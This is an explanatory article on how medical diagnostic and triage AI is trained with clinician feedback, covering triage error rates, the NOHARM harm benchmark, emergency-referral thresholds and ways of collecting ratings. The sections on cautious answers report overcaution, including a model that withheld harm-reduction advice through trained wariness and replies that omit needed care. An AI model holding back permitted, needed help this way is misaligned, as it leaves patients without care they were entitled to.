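# Avoiding harmful clinical recommendations from AI diagnostic systems trained with human feedback

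## Diagnostic and triage systems and how human feedback trains them

AI diagnostic and triage systems are programs that suggest what illness a patient may have, what a clinician should do next, or how to triage the patient. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care and where: at home, with a family doctor, or in an emergency department. Hospitals have for years used such programs to read scans and flag patients whose condition is worsening. More recently, patients have begun describing their symptoms to general-purpose chatbots that no hospital chose for them. A wrong suggestion can delay treatment of a heart attack or send a healthy person for an invasive test. Developers try to prevent this partly by training the systems on the judgments of doctors and nurses. How well that works depends on what those judgments contain.

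### Classifiers and language models

A classifier takes one kind of input and returns an output from a fixed set. An image reader takes a CT scan of the head and returns "bleed" or "no bleed". A deterioration score takes a hospital patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results and returns a number for the risk of collapse in the coming hours. To build the image reader, developers ask radiologists to label thousands of scans, then adjust the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For a deterioration score, the label is often an event in the patient's chart, such as a transfer to intensive care, which is itself a clinician's decision.

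A language model takes in free text, sometimes with images, and produces text. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, makes the same distinction. It says that non-generative models do jobs such as classification and risk prediction and generally give reproducible results, whereas a generative model may return different outputs for the same input and can cover many clinical disciplines. The FDA adds that the companies that build the large general models usually do not intend them as medical devices, a term with a legal definition. Other firms adapt them for medical use.

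A clinician can label the right output for every training case for a classifier, but nobody can do so for a language model, whose answers can be any length and on any subject. Developers of language models therefore supplement examples to imitate with human feedback training, which adjusts the model using people's judgments of its outputs (comparisons, scores, checklists or corrections).

### How widely people use them

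Classifiers are concentrated in imaging departments. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide to the FDA's public list of authorised AI devices, counts 1,614 entries after the September 4, 2026 update, 76% of them in radiology. The total was just above 1,300 after the December 2025 update, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). These figures count products allowed on the market and give little indication of how many patients each product reaches.

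There is better evidence on doctors' own use of AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,692 US physicians who responded in January and February. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. Much of this use was for reading and paperwork, with 39% using AI to summarise research and standards of care and 19% using it to draft replies to patients' messages. Only 17% used it for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The figures are self-reported, and "assistive diagnosis" could mean an image reader or a chatbot.

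Chatbots have spread faster among the public. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in May that 29% of US adults consult AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that a quarter of adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The second use is triage, whether or not the chatbot's maker built it for that.

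The companies' numbers are larger and vaguer. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number of people worldwide asking ChatGPT health-related questions at more than 300 million a week in July. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) had put it at 230 million. OpenAI did not explain the difference, and both totals include people with less serious questions, such as how to prepare for an appointment, so they are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

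### One message, from training to reply

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt "kinda tight" since he carried the shopping upstairs, says he probably slept funny, and asks for a stretch. He doesn't mention his age. Either a strained muscle or a heart attack would explain the tightness, and doctors treat chest tightness that comes on with effort as a possible heart emergency until tests rule it out. The chatbot's reply depends on several stages of development, most of them completed long before he wrote.

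In pretraining, developers gather an enormous body of text and have the model repeatedly predict the next word, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) slightly each time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The text probably includes both cardiology lectures and forum threads in which strangers attribute chest pain to a bad mattress. Clinicians wrote some of it, but they do not meaningfully supervise this stage. The FDA observes that the datasets are often so large that even the developers typically cannot know everything in them. After pretraining alone, a model might continue the man's message in the style of a forum thread.

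**Imitation of good answers.** Next, people write the answers they would like to see, and developers train the model to reproduce them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's work on GPT-3, is the best-known published template. OpenAI hired 40 contractors on the basis of a screening test and used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Medical developers often start from existing documents instead. A 2025 review, *Large language models for disease diagnosis*, counted 49 studies that trained models on medical text such as clinical notes, dialogues and reports, and another 43 that combined text with images. Clinicians shape this stage directly when they write or check the example answers. Their influence is indirect when developers reuse old notes, which were written to document patients rather than to teach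 a model how to answer them. After this stage, the man would at least get an answer in the form of a doctor's reply.

In feedback training, the model learns from people's judgments of its own answers. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Such rankings are preference data, which record which answer a rater judged better. The researchers used them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer the raters would prefer. The main model then answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an optimisation procedure adjusted the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

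Nobody supplied labels for those last prompts. Raters influenced the answers only through the reward model, so a small number of human judgments governed a very large number of answers. Suppose a nurse had compared two replies to a message like the man's, one offering a stretch and some reassurance, the other asking about sweating and breathlessness and telling him to call an ambulance. Choosing the second would push the model towards that kind of reply for every similar message afterwards, while a rater who liked the shorter, friendlier reply would push it the other way. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", which in their case meant mostly their contractors and researchers. They also found that the trained model could still miss a false premise in a request, and the man's message contains one, the remark about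 having slept funny. Their model dates from 2022 and current ones are far more capable, but developers still use preference data. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, lists them in its summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5.

In a medical version, clinicians can replace the contractors, but their time is expensive. The radiology review *Decoding large language models for radiology* attributes the method's slow adoption in that field to the large amount of feedback it needs from radiologists. Rubrics can reduce the work required of clinicians. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for marking an answer to a particular case, such as "tells the patient to seek emergency care". In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians edited draft rubrics, which the researchers then used as the training reward. The researchers credit the physicians' edits with making triage and escalation more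 consistent. *ConRub-Med* (2026) automates more of the process. Three language models propose criteria, a fourth keeps only those supported by all three, and two medical experts judge the rubrics' relevance afterwards. The amount of work done by clinicians can therefore differ considerably between systems described as using "medical feedback".

It is harder to tell how much physicians' feedback is used to train the commercial chatbots. OpenAI reports that more than 260 physicians across 26 specialties have reviewed over 700,000 example answers, and that their feedback is turned into rubrics that help researchers measure answer quality. OpenAI also mentions "dedicated training" for health, but does not describe how much the physicians' reviews are used in that training rather than in testing.

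**Product instructions.** The company that offers the chatbot then adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt in Claude's own apps encourages certain behaviours and changes periodically, but updates to it do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build on the model. A firm that uses Claude in a hospital's patient portal therefore has to write its own instructions on emergencies and decide whether a clinician reads them. Outsiders can seldom check such wording. Willison (2026) noted in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that, as of April 2026, Anthropic was the only major laboratory to publish the prompts for its chat products.

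Finally, the model generates an answer one word or word-fragment at a time, with some randomness at each step, so the same message can get different replies. Small changes in wording can also change the reply. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, a US public radio report from 2026, describes an Oxford experiment in which two participants described the same life-threatening headache to a chatbot. It told the one who called it the worst headache of their life to go to the emergency room, and told the one who left that phrase out to take aspirin and stay home. OpenAI responded that the experiment used an older model and that it has since corrected some of these problems. A man who writes "kinda tight" runs the same risk. No clinician sees a consumer chatbot's answer before he does, but if a doctor's office uses the model to draft portal replies, someone there may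 catch a bad one before sending it.

### How to count and name the errors

Testers use two rates to describe a system that raises alarms. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. A doctor looking at an alarm wants to know a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the chance that the alarm is right. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the condition.

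Suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity assesses 1,000 people who report chest tightness, of whom 20 (2%) are having a heart attack.

| | Heart attack | No heart attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are correct, or about 15%, mostly because so many of the people tested are well. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the condition, 69% of the same system's alarms would be correct. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The system in the table gives the correct output for 90% of people, but a program that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate and miss all 20 heart attacks.

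The same arithmetic works for a language model once someone has sorted its free-text replies into categories, such as "sent the patient to emergency care" and "did not". The two main triage errors are under-triage, which is rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage, which is rating it as more urgent. Recommending stretching and a doctor's appointment next week is under-triage if the man is having a heart attack, and recommending an ambulance is over-triage if he has pulled a muscle. In a test by Mount Sinai researchers that KIOS also covered, chatbots under-triaged 52% of emergency cases, so their sensitivity for emergencies was about 48%. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT.

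A single reply can contain errors of omission, errors of commission, or both. An error of omission is a failure to recommend a needed action, such as an urgent electrocardiogram. An error of commission is a harmful recommendation, such as telling a man on blood thinners to take ibuprofen.

All of these terms depend on a reference standard, which is the diagnosis or urgency level that testers treat as correct when they score a system. The choice of standard can change whether the same advice counts as correct. Suppose the man goes to hospital and tests show a strained muscle. "Go to the emergency department" was over-triage if scored against that final diagnosis, but probably correct if scored against the judgment of a panel of doctors who saw only his message. The panel seems the fairer standard for advice given before any tests, although doctors reading the same few lines may disagree.

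### What a rater can see

Human feedback records what a rater thought of an answer, but harm depends on what happens to the patient. Better raters do not solve this problem. The nurse who compared two replies to the chest-tightness message could judge only whether the text looked like good advice, because she did not know what was wrong with the man, whether he would follow the advice, or how he was the next morning.

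In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the final answer automatically. *ConRub-Med* starts from the observation that many open-ended medical questions have no comparably easy check, and that answers may be partly right, incomplete, or wrong in ways that matter clinically. Expert judgment then substitutes for the outcome, often well, because experienced clinicians know which omissions kill people. But training on that judgment may improve some abilities more than others. The gains in *ClinAlign* were mainly in helpfulness and safety, and its scores on tests that rely on medical reasoning changed little.

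OpenAI had a panel of physicians compare its model's answers with answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated the model higher on every criterion. This is good evidence of the quality of the written answers, but it does not measure how many patients got the right care. User satisfaction is weaker evidence. In a Pew Research Center survey, 95% of people who use chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, but a man whose chest tightness eased after he stretched would presumably also call the advice helpful, whatever had caused the tightness.

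Developers could in principle follow up with patients and train on the outcomes, but those outcomes sit in medical records, which are private, slow to accumulate, and full of events unrelated to the advice. ChatGPT users in the United States can now connect their medical records to the chatbot, but OpenAI has committed not to train its foundation models on those records or on conversations that use them. The commitment protects patients' privacy, but it also means that if the model tells a man to stretch and his records later show a heart attack, OpenAI will not use that fact to train the model.

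## Defining and scoring a harmful recommendation

Because raters cannot see what later happens to the patient, developers have to decide in advance which recommendations count as harmful and how much each one matters. A general rule such as "never give dangerous advice" is little help. Developers have to set the standard case by case, since ibuprofen is reasonable advice for a sprained ankle but a bad idea for a man on blood thinners. They should also set it before training starts, because they can easily adjust a later standard to fit what the model already does.

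*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that a developer could copy. NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) tests finished systems, but a developer needs its first steps before training. These are to list the actions a clinician could take in each case, then have specialists rate the benefit or harm of taking each action and of omitting it. The July 2026 version of the paper replaces most of the results and scores in the first version, from December 2025.

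### Listing the actions and rating them

The researchers started from 16,399 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question about a patient and the specialist answers from the records. They narrowed these to 4,356 recent ones with an answer, and three physicians picked out 149 candidates. Specialists then reviewed the candidates, and a single rejection excluded a case. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. For every case, specialists also chose ten changes of detail that should not change the right advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

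Requiring unanimous approval produces a clear answer key, but it probably also removes the questions on which good specialists disagree. A developer who copies the method will know least about how the system behaves on those questions.

To list the possible actions, the researchers asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations on each case. With the help of two models, a physician merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, about 42 per case. The actions are specific, down to an antibiotic's dose and duration. Asking models is a sensible way to collect the mistakes that models make. But the list omits any harmful action that none of the eight suggested, and the scoring counts only recommendations that match a listed action. A developer could fill some of the gaps from incident reports and clinicians' memories of cases that went wrong.

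Three physicians rated each action without seeing one another's ratings. The full panel of 29 physicians, including 23 specialists, produced 12,747 ratings. The nine-point scale they used combines the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, a way of judging whether an action's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, with the World Health Organization's grades of harm. The WHO grades harm as severe, roughly, if it shortens life, does lasting damage or requires life-saving treatment. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the man from the previous section whose chest felt tight after he carried the shopping upstairs. Its entries are illustrations, not a panel's ratings.

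| Rating | Meaning | Possible entry for the man with chest tightness |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Severe harm if omitted | Get emergency assessment now |
| 8 | Moderate harm if omitted | Do not drive yourself there |
| 7 | Mild harm if omitted | Take a list of your medicines |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | Chew an aspirin while you wait |
| 3 | Mild harm if done | Book an X-ray of the spine |
| 2 | Moderate harm if done | Take ibuprofen for the tightness |
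| 1 | Severe harm if done | Stretch, and see a doctor next week |

A list of forbidden statements would cover only the bottom three rows. With the top three, a grader can also mark a reply down for what it omits. A reply that tells the man to stretch without mentioning emergency care makes two severe errors on this scale, one of commission and one of omission.

The three physicians mostly agreed, with ratings that fell within a three-point span for 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians did, and otherwise moved it down a grade. This is a cautious rule for publishing failure rates. A developer screening training examples for dangerous advice might prefer to treat an action as severe if any one physician does, since wrongly discarding an example does little harm.

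### Turning the ratings into a score

The systems answer in free text, so a grader has to identify which of the listed actions each answer contains. Wu and colleagues used two of Google's Gemini models as the grader. One extracts the actions and matches them to the list, and the other reviews the matches. On 1,410 labels from three physicians, the grader's agreement with the physicians was 0.80 (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.78. The grader therefore matches actions about as reliably as another physician, although it may record an omission when an answer implies an action without stating it.

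Two measures follow from the matches. Precision is the share of the recommended actions that experts rated appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the answer includes. The main score, F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer that makes one correct recommendation but omits most of what the patient needs might have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2. Its F1 score would be 0.33, far below the arithmetic mean of 0.6, so a system cannot earn a high score by recommending very little. A length penalty discourages recommending everything. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24, and any answer with a severe error scores zero for that case.

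The December 2025 version had three scores. Safety penalised harmful errors according to their severity. Completeness measured how many of the appropriate actions an answer covered, much like recall, and Restraint measured how far an answer kept to appropriate actions, much like precision. A combined score makes products easier to rank, but a developer should also keep the separate scores, because a model that leaves out necessary tests needs different training from one that orders harmful tests.

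Wu and colleagues chose the weights 1, 8 and 24 by searching for values at which small changes would barely alter the ranking of the models. That is a reasonable way to choose weights for ranking models, but it is not evidence that patients consider a severe harm 24 times as bad as a mild one. A developer who copied the weights into a training reward would be adopting that ratio as a value judgment, though nobody had judged it to be right.

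### How the models did

The main analysis in the July 2026 version covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following the recommendations as written could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. For comparison, the researchers scored a hypothetical system that recommends nothing. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so the worst model's rate was only about a third lower.

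In the December version, the worst of 31 models reached 22.2%, and omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors. The rise to 24.6% does not mean that models got worse, because both the models and the scoring changed in between.

The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. In mid-July, Mullie (2026) announced in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* that his company's tool ranked first for safety. Fortune (2026) also reported that Doximity ranked first, in a comparison that included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Later that month AMBOSS, which sells a competing tool, claimed first place for itself. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the four tools' rates of severe error, so a hospital choosing among them should give these claims little weight, though both may have matched the leaderboard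 when they were made.

Even the advantage of clinical tools over general models is uncertain. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports the opposite result from a study at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Three general models outperformed two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 100 questions from physicians, with answers graded partly on avoiding harm. The two studies used different questions and model versions, which may be enough to explain the conflict. Results also depend on how harm is defined. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a proposal for automated harm scoring, an earlier study by Draelos and colleagues judged 5% to 13% of four older models' answers to patients' questions "unsafe". Comparing that range with NOHARM's requires knowing what each panel would have called unsafe.

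Two further results suggest the headline rates may make the products people use look better than they are. Every model did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice. Testers also typed a subset of the cases into the products by hand. Wherever the researchers had both scores, the products scored lower this way than through the software interface, although the tests took place on different dates.

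All these percentages measure potential harm. No patient received the advice, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading the rates as real-world event rates. A doctor might have ignored a bad recommendation or supplied a missing one. The cases also come from a single academic centre and mostly concern low-acuity outpatients whose problems had puzzled their doctors. The rates are a weaker guide to harm on hospital wards, and weaker still for patients describing their own symptoms to a chatbot, because a physician wrote every NOHARM question and the system had to answer without asking any of its own.

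### Why a cautious-sounding answer can be dangerous

Recommending nothing did worse than every model because doctors send these questions when something may need doing, and in more than a third of the cases, omitting the needed action risked severe harm. Medicine's rule against doing harm is therefore a poor reason to hold back, since an uninvestigated cancer can harm a patient even when nobody has made a false statement.

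For a man whose tightness came on with effort, the reply "It's probably a strain, but keep an eye on it and see a doctor if it gets worse" leaves out the only recommendation that matters, even though it sounds prudent and each half could be good advice for somebody. Such omissions are also hard to catch. A doctor checking an answer can spot a wrong dose on the page, but to notice a missing test she has to think of the test herself. This is harder still for the patient, who is asking because he does not know what the answer should contain.

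Recommending more does not always make a system safer. In the December version, Wu and colleagues plotted Safety against Restraint for 176 models and combinations of models, and Safety peaked at intermediate Restraint. Very unrestrained systems recommended harmful actions, while very restrained systems omitted necessary ones. Making GPT-5 less restrained through prompts improved its Safety, but the same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe. A developer therefore needs to know which side of the peak a system is on before training it to be more careful or more thorough.

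In the same version, the control that recommended nothing made severe errors in more cases than any model, yet it made fewer severe errors in total than the worst models. The control makes every possible error of omission but none of commission, so a model can exceed its total only by adding more harmful recommendations than the omissions it avoids. Because the worst models made more severe errors in fewer cases, they must have made multiple errors in some of them. A developer should look at both counts, because the share of cases with a severe error does not show how many such errors each case contains.

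*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered test of omissions, suggests that a model's caution can depend on the subject. It scores the harm from what an answer leaves out on a scale of 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several emergency scenarios. In one scenario about harm reduction, meaning advice that makes a risky activity less dangerous, it averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less. Companies train models to be wary of some subjects, which may explain the gap. A developer who tested only for omissions in emergencies would have missed it.

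NOHARM's figure of over 80% may somewhat overstate the role of omissions. The grader can miss an action that the advice only implies, and a competent doctor would often do the obvious things without a reminder. The second reason does not apply to a patient alone with a chatbot, and it applies only partly to doctors. In a randomised trial on the same cases, doctors often left out good recommendations that the AI had given them.

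### The threshold for emergency care

For triage, a developer must decide how likely an emergency must be before the system sends someone to hospital. That threshold follows from how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. Let p be the probability that the person has an emergency. Let C_under be the harm from a missed emergency that prompt care would have prevented, and C_over the burden of an unnecessary visit.

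Sending the person is a mistake only if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. Keeping the person at home is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × C_under. Sending is better when

p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over,

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

If a missed emergency counts 50 times as much as an unnecessary visit, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. At a ratio of 10 it is about 9%, and at 200 it is about 0.5%. If we treat a missed emergency as a severe harm and an unnecessary visit as a mild one, NOHARM's weights of 24 and 1 give a threshold of 4%.

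In the previous section's example, 20 of 1,000 people with chest tightness were having a heart attack, which is almost exactly the 2% threshold. If an unnecessary visit counts as one unit of harm and a missed heart attack as 50, sending everybody causes 980 units and sending nobody causes 1,000, so without more information the two policies are about equally harmful. Following the imperfect alarm system causes only 198 units, 98 from unnecessary visits and 100 from the two missed heart attacks. The alarm does less harm than either policy at any ratio between about 5 and 441, so people who disagree widely about the ratio can still agree to use the alarm.

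They may well disagree about which of two systems is safer. Cortico (2026), a Canadian company that sells software to clinics, tested 11 models on 250 simulated patients. The model it ranked safest, GPT-5.2, missed 5 of 156 urgent cases but unnecessarily escalated 71% of routine ones. The model with the most misses failed to escalate 26 urgent cases. Emergencies are much rarer among people who ask a chatbot about a symptom than among Cortico's patients, so a fairer comparison applies the same rates to the 1,000 people with chest tightness. GPT-5.2 would miss fewer than one heart attack on average and send about 696 people to hospital unnecessarily, for a total of 728 units at a ratio of 50. The model with the most misses would miss about three heart attacks, but its total would still be lower if it escalated fewer than 57% of the routine cases. Ranking the models by misses alone would hide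 this because it gives unnecessary visits no weight. The patients were simulated, the figures come from a press release, and GPT-5.2 is no longer a current model, but the same arithmetic applies to any pair of systems.

Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so it cannot fix a system that is poor at distinguishing emergencies from other cases. ChatGPT Health missed emergencies in the Mount Sinai test and also sent 64% of people who did not need immediate care to the emergency room, as Tangermann reported in *ChatGPT Health Is Staggeringly Bad at Recognizing Life-Threatening Medical Emergencies*.

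The formula also has to be adapted for a language model, which gives advice but usually no trustworthy probability. The rating panel is the natural place to use it. Specialists can estimate how many of 100 people who sent this exact message would turn out to have an emergency, and if the answer is two or more, they rate emergency assessment as an action the system must not omit. Real triage also has intermediate options, such as a same-day appointment, and each boundary between two levels of urgency needs its own ratio. It is often best to ask a question first. Asking the man whether he is sweating or short of breath takes seconds and may change p a lot, though a reassuring answer may not bring it below 2%.

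### The harms of over-triage

An unnecessary visit can mean lost sleep, lost pay and, in the United States, a large bill. It can also lead to tests that carry risks, such as an invasive procedure that follows an ambiguous scan and finds nothing. NOHARM accounts for some of this harm. Its worked example of an uncomplicated urinary infection includes sending the patient to the emergency room among the harmful actions. But the raters were told to consider only medical harm to that patient, so their ratings leave out bills and crowding. A developer who relied on those ratings alone would set C_over too low.

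The formula also assumes that C_over is the same for every unnecessary visit, however many there are. That is close enough for one clinic's software, but a chatbot with millions of users could crowd waiting rooms until each additional unnecessary visit delays care for someone who is really ill. C_over therefore rises with the number of people the system sends for care, and the right threshold rises with it.

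Over-triage also makes people trust the warning less. Cortico compares GPT-5.2's behaviour to the alerts in electronic health records, which have gone off so often that clinicians have lost trust in them. At GPT-5.2's rates, about 715 of the 1,000 people would get a warning, roughly 19 of whom would be having a heart attack. If a tenth of the people who got the warning ignored it, about two heart attacks would go untreated, three times as many as the model would miss.

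### Who should set the ratio

Medical evidence can show how much damage an hour's delay does to a heart, but deciding how many unnecessary hospital visits are worth one heart attack caught in time is a value judgment. Most of those who might make it have a stake in the answer. A chatbot company risks a lawsuit over a missed emergency and pays nothing for an unnecessary visit, so it has reason to over-triage. An insurer or an overcrowded hospital may have the opposite incentive. Patients bear the consequences of both errors, though not equally. Someone who lives two hours from a hospital, or has no insurance, may reasonably want a different threshold from someone who lives across the street.

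A system's recommendations imply a ratio between the two harms even if nobody set one. A model that sends people to hospital only when the chance of an emergency reaches 10% treats a missed emergency as nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit. That ratio may reflect the habits of the doctors the developer hired as raters, and an emergency physician who sees the missed heart attacks may have different habits from a family doctor who sees mostly strained muscles.

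When a hospital or health service runs the system, the most defensible choice is for the organisation responsible for the patients' care to set the ratio together with patients and clinicians from both primary and emergency care. It should record the ratio before training, with separate values for conditions depending on how much delay matters. It should also check whether the system's advice would change across the range of ratios that reasonable people defend. A consumer chatbot has no such organisation to set the ratio. Its maker picks one, deliberately or by default, for people in every kind of health system, and should at least publish it so that doctors and patients can challenge it.

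## Collecting feedback from clinicians

Once a developer has decided how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary visit, clinicians have to apply that decision to thousands of messages and replies. They can record their judgments in several forms, which differ in cost and in which errors they miss. The table shows each form applied to the man with the tight chest.

| Form of feedback | What the clinician does | What it costs | What it tends to miss |
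|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Marks his message "emergency" | Little time per case | Faults in the wording or details of a reply |
| Example answer | Writes the reply she would send | The most writing | Dangerous replies that she would never write |
| Pairwise preference | Picks the better of two replies | Reading both replies | Faults that both replies share |
| Rubric | Lists what a reply should and should not contain | Slow to write, but usable for every later reply to that message | Anything she forgets to list |
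| Edit | Corrects a drafted reply | Usually less than writing from scratch | Omissions that the draft does not bring to mind |
| Judgment after the outcome | Marks the reply knowing what happened to him | Months of waiting, and access to records | Patients whom nobody followed up |

### What each form adds

Labels suit classifiers but are too coarse for a language model's replies. The label "emergency" fits both a reply that tells a patient to call an ambulance and one that tells him to drive himself to hospital, which could kill him and other people on the road.

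Example answers show a model what to do but give it no practice in avoiding mistakes, and a strong model may already write fuller replies than doctors. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while a typical model's ran to 200 to 500. On HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health conversations, doctors who wrote without AI help scored lowest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Doctors could improve September 2024 models' answers by editing them, but the April 2025 models scored higher without their help. OpenAI cautioned that doctors do not normally write chat-style replies, so these scores are weak evidence of their medical skill. The scores do suggest that a developer with a strong model should pay doctors to look for its mistakes before paying them to write whole replies.

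Pairwise preferences record which of two replies a doctor prefers, but not whether either is safe. If one reply tells a patient to stretch and the other tells him to take ibuprofen when both are unsafe, the doctor still has to choose one, and the record looks the same as a choice between two good replies. An option to mark both as unsafe solves this with little extra work. Preferences can also undervalue questions such as "Are you short of breath?" because they contain no advice yet. *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) stored three further rounds of conversation with each candidate reply, which shows where a question led.

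To save experts' time, Dou and colleagues had language models do the labelling, guided by rules that included flowcharts of how doctors proceed. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, had a model both write the criteria and score the answers, and they cite the high cost of senior experts. A model's labels may differ from those clinicians would give, and Dou and colleagues note that GPT-4's preferences deviated markedly from physicians'. GPT-4 is an old model, but anyone who replaces clinicians with a newer one should first check on a sample how often it agrees with them.

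Rubrics can record omissions, because a criterion such as "tells him to call an ambulance" applies whether or not a reply mentions ambulances. They also let clinicians say how much each fault matters. In *WHBench*, an answer loses five points for failing one of the safety criteria and one point for failing a formatting criterion.

Edits give more precise feedback on what a draft says. The 11 physicians who checked the tasks in *PhysicianBench* (2026) saw the text before and after each proposed change, then approved or rejected the change and gave a reason. Reasons are worth collecting because without them a developer cannot tell a safety correction from a change of style. Clinicians who focus on editing a draft can overlook what it omits, so they should list the actions the patient needs before opening it. After a system is released, doctors also produce edits when they correct its drafts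 at work.

Only judgments made after the outcome is known draw on what happened to the patient. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue that medical AI relies too much on opinion, and describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure. One of her drugs, diltiazem, was making her legs swell, and the furosemide she took for the swelling was worsening her low potassium. Her physician replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and she improved. The clinical tool OpenEvidence, which based its answer on guidelines, recommended increasing the furosemide. A rater who checked that answer against the same guidelines might well have approved it.

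Even when a patient's outcome is known, a physician can't be sure which advice was better, because no one saw how the patient would have done on the other plan. Knowing the outcome can also distort the physician's rating. A physician who has read that a patient had a heart attack will find the warning signs in the patient's message more obvious than they were when it was sent. A developer can limit this distortion by collecting a rating before revealing the outcome, asking for a revised rating afterward, and keeping both.

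### Choosing the raters

There is little evidence for matching physicians to answers in their own specialty, such as having cardiologists rate answers about hearts. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed with their colleagues about as often inside their own specialty as outside it. But Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Developers can avoid this problem by recording every rater's specialty, country and workplace from the start.

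Practice setting may matter more for triage. A cardiologist mostly sees patients whom another doctor has already selected, while a family doctor or a nurse on a telephone advice line hears every day from people no doctor has screened. Most of these people turn out to be well, and emergency physicians see the few who don't. A panel for a public chatbot needs emergency physicians as well as family doctors or advice-line nurses.

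A clinician's country matters because good advice depends on the local health system. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), clinicians adapting HealthBench for Japan rewrote part of a rubric for a question from a 50-year-old about cancer screening. The new version rewards an answer for saying that the patient should repeat a stool test every year if it is negative and have a colonoscopy if it is positive, as is standard in Japan. A rater elsewhere might reasonably prefer other advice. Recruiting clinicians from many countries solves this problem only if each case also reaches someone who practises where the patient lives.

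### Blinding and sampling

Raters should not know whether a person or a model wrote a reply, or which model, because they may favour a source they trust. Physicians rated the answers of OpenAI's model above those of other physicians, but OpenAI does not say whether the raters knew the source of each answer. Hiding the source may not be enough, since a rater could often tell a doctor's 94-word answer from a model's 400-word answer. The developer should also randomise the order of the replies and collect each rating before the raters see one another's. The experts in *WHBench* answered without access to their colleagues' responses.

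Developers need to sample emergencies deliberately, since 1,000 random messages about chest tightness would contain only about 20 heart attacks, and rarer emergencies might not appear at all. They can ask physicians to write such cases or to try to make the model fail. OpenAI used the second method for *HealthBench Professional*, its newer test built on clinicians' conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples came from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. OpenAI chose examples that were difficult for its own models, so the test may include few examples of errors that only other companies' models make.

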